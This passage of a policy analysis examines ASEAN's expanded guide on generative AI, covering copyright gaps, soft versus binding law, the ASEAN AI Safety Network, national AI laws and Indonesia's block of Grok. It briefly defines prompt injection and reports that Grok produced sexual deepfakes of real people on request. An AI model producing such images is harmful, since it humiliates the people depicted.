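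Signed records are therefore better at confirming genuine material than at exposing fakes. If a central bank signed all its videos, broadcasters could check a surprising announcement before repeating it. A customer who receives a call from a cloned voice can't make that check, because an ordinary phone call has no signed record.

The Guide concludes that technical solutions need policies and enforcement to support them, but leaves these to national governments. ASEAN itself would share good practice and collect examples. AI Verify Foundation is more specific and recommends working with publishers to display provenance details and standardising which kinds of edits need a label, since viewers may judge a retouched photograph differently from an entirely artificial one.

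### Which risks have a remedy

The Guide does not say which of its six risks each recommendation addresses, but most of the links are easy to see. Better data and regional benchmarks could reduce bias. Testing and development guidelines could reduce mistakes, and the work on personal data addresses privacy. Provenance and public education apply to both deepfakes and disinformation.

Security has three of the 14 items, more than any other area. They cover attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that make a model misbehave. The Guide says that comprehensive global guidance on security by design already exists, so ASEAN's version might add little beyond adapting it to the region. For misalignment and loss of control, the main recommendation is to share research. The Singapore framework also calls for faster research and more investment in it.

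The Guide offers no clear remedy for some of the risks it raises. It warns about energy and water use, but none of the 14 items deals with either. The Singapore framework recommends measuring AI's carbon footprint and developing more efficient hardware. The framework also suggests teaching people not to treat chatbots as human, which the Guide's item on education does not mention.

The most obvious gap is copyright, which is one of the six main risks. The 14 items mention intellectual property only to say that disclosure rules should protect the developers' own. The introduction to the data section mentions "usage rights", and a shared pool of open datasets could reduce the need to copy protected works. But no item addresses whether developers need permission to train on a novel or a song, or should pay to do so.

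AI Verify Foundation sets out the dispute but does not answer these questions either. Copyright owners fear that AI systems will compete with them, and they want payment through licences and the right to opt out of legal exceptions that allow data mining. Others argue that training does not infringe copyright because it does not use the creative expression in a work, and that asking every owner for consent would be impractical. The framework recommends an open dialogue between all sides.

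ASEAN could have proposed such a dialogue without telling any country what its law should say. It may have avoided copyright exceptions because they are a matter for national law, although the Guide proposes a common regional approach to data protection, much of which is also a matter for national law. For data protection, however, ASEAN's authorities already had a framework and an annual forum to build on.

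## What "voluntary" means and what has come of the Guide

In the Guide's conclusion, ASEAN recommends that member states apply the recommendations "on a voluntary basis" and states that the Guide may not be read as changing any party's rights or obligations under a member state's laws. "Any party" covers companies and individuals as well as governments. A developer does not break the law merely by ignoring the advice, and a hospital that follows the advice on personal data must still obey its country's data protection law. ASEAN also notes that some general duties, such as reporting a leak of personal data, may already apply to generative AI.

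Lawyers call texts like the Guide soft law, meaning that governments agree on them but they are not legally binding. Parts of the Guide could still become binding indirectly if a regulator made them a licence condition or a bank wrote them into a contract with a software supplier. The obligation would then come from the licence or the contract.

The recommendations address only policymakers at the ASEAN level, so it is hard to see how a member state would apply them. Vietnam, for example, cannot convene an ASEAN forum or agree on a regional list of testing tools by itself. The most sensible reading is probably that governments should support these projects when they meet as ASEAN and use whatever works at home, such as the seven principles. But the Guide does not say this explicitly, so a government that did nothing at home could fairly claim to be following it.

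### The case for soft law, and the objections

Early coverage, such as Baker McKenzie's and the Jakarta Post's, was mostly descriptive. Later commentary is mainly about the voluntary approach that both guides share, and much less about what ASEAN wrote on generative AI. *Beyond the Matrix*, by a research intern at the Washington think tank CSIS, and Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* criticise both guides. Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide* (2024), which called for a binding treaty or code of conduct on high-risk AI, covers only the 2024 Guide.

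Supporters of soft law can argue first that much of the region could not enforce a single strict rule, because ASEAN's members differ in capacity. In a ranking of governments' readiness for AI that CSIS cites, Singapore came second, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste still had no personal data protection laws in place by early 2026, according to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, and only about a third of people in Timor-Leste used the internet in 2023.

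Modern Diplomacy draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that voluntary adoption leaves the least prepared countries with the least oversight. It argues that a treaty could phase in duties and provide technical assistance, as the EU's AI Act does. This is a good answer to the claim that binding rules must be uniform. It is less convincing on capacity, because Laos most needs money and trained staff, which ASEAN can provide without a treaty.

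The speed of the technology is also a reason to draft rules broadly, which is possible whether or not they are binding. Guidance has the advantage that ministers can welcome a new guide at a yearly meeting, while a parliament may need years to amend a law. But guidance goes out of date too. The Guide's passage on self-improving agents already looks dated, and a year after its release the ministers were still citing the same text in ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026). Legislators can also pass a general law and leave the details to regulators. Thailand's draft AI law, for example, would let each sector's regulators decide which uses are high-risk.

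ASEAN also decides by consensus, and its members avoid interfering in each other's affairs. Trajano (2025) adds in *Charting ASEAN’s Path to AI Governance* that, unlike the EU, it has no parliament with the power to legislate. A reluctant government can therefore delay a strict rule, whereas a voluntary text commits members to little. Modern Diplomacy offers as a counterexample the 2002 treaty on haze, the smoke from land and forest fires that drifts across borders. The treaty is a mixed precedent, because Indonesia, where much of the smoke originates, did not ratify it until 2014.

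A better counterexample is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which the member states signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, although countries will move at different speeds (Cepeda, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, 2026). It is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, in May 2027 (Ranosa-Joshi, *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, 2026). ASEAN's secretary-general called the agreement legally binding but described its AI content as "cooperation in emerging technologies" (Kao, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026), which sounds more like joint work than duties for developers. The agreement took several years to negotiate (CNA, *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*, 2026).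 Consensus evidently allows binding agreements, but it makes them slow to reach and probably mild on subjects where members disagree.

The remaining argument is about trade, since a company that sells a chatbot in six countries would rather meet one set of expectations than six. Huang and Lee, writing on the legal website LawTech.Asia, recommend both guides as a basis for national frameworks, partly because a shared starting point would make the rules more compatible. They think the guides suit the region better than laws from elsewhere, though they accept that each government would have much to adapt. Huang, who wrote in a personal capacity, is Google's head of AI policy for Asia-Pacific. Google would have to comply with any binding rules, so its staff are not neutral on this question.

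A Lowy Institute commentary on ASEAN's general approach also predicts that compatible rules will help trade, especially for the small and medium-sized firms that make up about 97% of the region's businesses. But it warns that a voluntary approach could produce fragmentation, with some members following the EU and others the United States or China. It proposes a regional mechanism to review whether members put the principles into practice. Trade is the weakest of the four arguments for soft law, because compatible rules lower costs only if countries adopt them, and a voluntary text does little to ensure that they will.

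CSIS argues that the lack of enforcement could weaken deterrence and consistency. Its most striking example is a Wall Street Journal investigation into Chinese engineers who took hard drives of training data to Malaysian data centres, where they could use export-restricted American chips. This is evidence of weak oversight of data centres, but not of a failure of the Guide, which does not deal with export controls. The Guide would also be hard to enforce as written, because a government can hardly violate a recommendation to "explore" something. A treaty with the same wording would therefore achieve little. Critics who want binding rules need to say what the rules would require, and most of the detail in their proposals comes from the EU.

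### What ASEAN has done since

ASEAN has so far produced more guidance and new bodies, but few of the practical tools the Guide suggests. In September 2025, IMDA listed only the two guides as the WG-AI's projects, along with meetings and training. The training included a seminar with Microsoft and a course for policymakers with Google and a Singaporean school of public policy.

According to Modern Diplomacy, the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025 to 2030) followed the Guide in March 2025. Kao describes it as a source of practical tools for member states. In July 2026, Kao was still speaking of "paving the way" for its effective implementation, which suggests much of the work lay ahead.

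The ministers' statement of January 2026 reports one project that resembles the Guide's proposed forum on shared responsibility. This public-private dialogue on AI gathered companies' views and produced recommendations from which each government can choose. ASEAN describes these as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks". The statement does not mention an agreed division of responsibility between developers and deployers.

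Security cooperation is further along. By January 2026, all member states had joined an information-sharing platform run by ASEAN's regional computer emergency response team, which deals with cyber threats and attacks. The platform resembles the Guide's proposal for sharing security knowledge, but it covers cybersecurity in general, and the ministers did not link the two.

The largest new initiative is the ASEAN AI Safety Network (AI SAFE), which could provide the exchange of safety research that the Guide recommends. It was not simply a result of the Guide, since the ministers endorsed the project at the same Bangkok meeting that released the Guide, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network*. Malaysia then led a feasibility study, and ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on the network on 26 October 2025. Like the Guide, the network is voluntary, and CADE's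 *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the leaders left ministers to define its operating framework and funding. CADE, which follows digital policy on behalf of civil society, welcomes the declaration's explicit role for civil society groups.

Official accounts differ on whether the network exists yet. In August 2025, Kao expected its formal establishment by early 2026. The January 2026 statement calls it "newly established" in one paragraph and refers to the commitment to "operationalise" it in another. The next day, Malaysia's digital minister said that its secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reports. In July, Kao said that formal establishment would come "within this year". By then the network had a declaration but had missed the early-2026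 date for its formal launch.

Common benchmarks and a regional testing framework have made less visible progress, and the ministers mentioned neither in January 2026. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would make results easier to reproduce and compare. Such standards usually go through several years of review and voting before publication, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*. ASEAN could adopt the standard later. Singapore leads the AI work of ASEAN's group on digital trade standards, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, so it is well placed to promote adoption. But a global testing method would not supply test questions in the region's languages.

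Singapore is also developing the food-label idea at home, where its digital ministry is consulting service providers on "nutrition labels" that would tell users how AI should and shouldn't be used. The country may make the labels voluntary at first and decide later whether to require them. They are meant for the public, while the disclosure the Guide recommends is mainly for companies that build on someone else's model.

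### National laws

Some member states have moved faster than ASEAN and toward more binding rules. The table, based mainly on Fulcrum and Trajano, shows the situation in early 2026.

| Country | Main measures | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI Law, passed in December 2025 | Binding, in stages from March 2026 |
| Thailand | Draft AI law; guidelines on generative AI from 2024 | Draft law not in force |
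| Indonesia | Planned presidential regulations on AI; general digital laws | General laws binding |
| Philippines | Rules on openness about AI in elections; data privacy law | Binding |
| Brunei | Guide on AI governance and ethics | Voluntary |
| Malaysia | National guidelines on AI governance and ethics | Voluntary |
| Singapore | Governance frameworks and a testing toolkit | Voluntary |
| Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | AI strategies in preparation | No dedicated AI law |
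| Timor-Leste | Digital plan that does not explicitly mention AI | No dedicated AI law |

No member state had a dedicated, binding AI law when Trajano wrote in September 2025, but Vietnam passed one three months later. The law takes effect over four years. Like the EU's, it sorts AI systems by risk, but it has fewer categories and classifies systems by their impact, while the EU focuses on how people use them. It also classifies only lawful systems, while the EU's risk scale includes banned ones. Vietnam passed the law together with revised laws on intellectual property and cybersecurity, and left much of the detail on enforcement for later.

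Vietnam's law and the Guide both emphasize risk, but this is weak evidence that one influenced the other, because many governments and international bodies recommend managing AI according to risk. Fulcrum traces the Vietnamese approach to the EU, South Korea and Japan. Thailand also first modelled its draft on the EU's AI Act, then adapted it to local conditions.

Thailand's guidelines on generative AI and Malaysia's national guidelines cannot have resulted from the Guide, because both date from 2024, before it came out. Malaysia's guidelines already emphasise responsibility shared between users, policymakers and developers. Both countries helped to write the Guide, so some of its ideas may have come from national governments.

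The clearest documented influence is in Brunei, which cited the 2024 Guide as an important source for its own guide. This gives some support to Huang and Lee's view that governments can build on ASEAN's work, but Brunei drew on the older text, and its guide is also voluntary. Fulcrum's survey identifies no national text that cites the expanded Guide. The Guide may have had less visible effects, for example on officials who helped draft it, but these would be hard to separate from other influences.

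National laws also make the trade argument more urgent. A medical chatbot could face stricter duties in Vietnam than in Malaysia, and if Thailand passes its draft, Thai health regulators might classify it differently again. Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, plans to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption*. That will be harder once companies and regulators have adapted to different national rules.

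ASEAN's next step does not seem to be a binding AI agreement. In 2024, the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives said the country would present a legal framework for AI to ASEAN when it chaired the bloc in 2026. But in July 2026, Kao said that a leaders' declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI was planned for the November summit.

### Indonesia and Grok

In January 2026, Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexual deepfakes. The authority had to come from Indonesian law, since the Guide gives no agency any powers. Indonesia was still preparing its special regulations on AI, but it already had general laws that cover AI systems. Trajano explains that its law on electronic information and transactions treats AI as an "electronic agent" and makes the operator liable unless someone can prove that the user was negligent. Other rules cover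 electronic systems and personal data. All of these predate the Guide, and its voluntary clause leaves them intact.

The Guide could therefore at most have helped officials understand the problem. It would not have helped them much, because it treats deepfake pornography as a frontier risk. ASEAN does also warn in the chapter on principles that people may create fake images that violate someone's privacy. The digital ministers met in Hanoi the same month as the block, and their joint statement mentions neither Grok nor deepfakes.

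Content provenance, the Guide's main answer to deepfakes, is a poor remedy here because a sexual image of a real person can humiliate that person even if everyone knows it is fake. The section on development and deployment is more useful. It describes human moderation and filters on user requests and system outputs, which can prevent such images from being made. The difficult question of how to divide responsibility between companies also mattered less than usual, because xAI both built Grok and offered it to the public.

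A working system for reporting AI incidents might have helped in ways that Indonesia could not alone. Governments that received reports of a chatbot producing such images could press the developer for a fix or prepare their own response before the images spread. The Guide recommends only a common understanding of incidents, and ASEAN's existing information-sharing platform is for cyber threats. That platform may well not cover a case like this, because a chatbot that makes a sexual image at a user's request has not been hacked.
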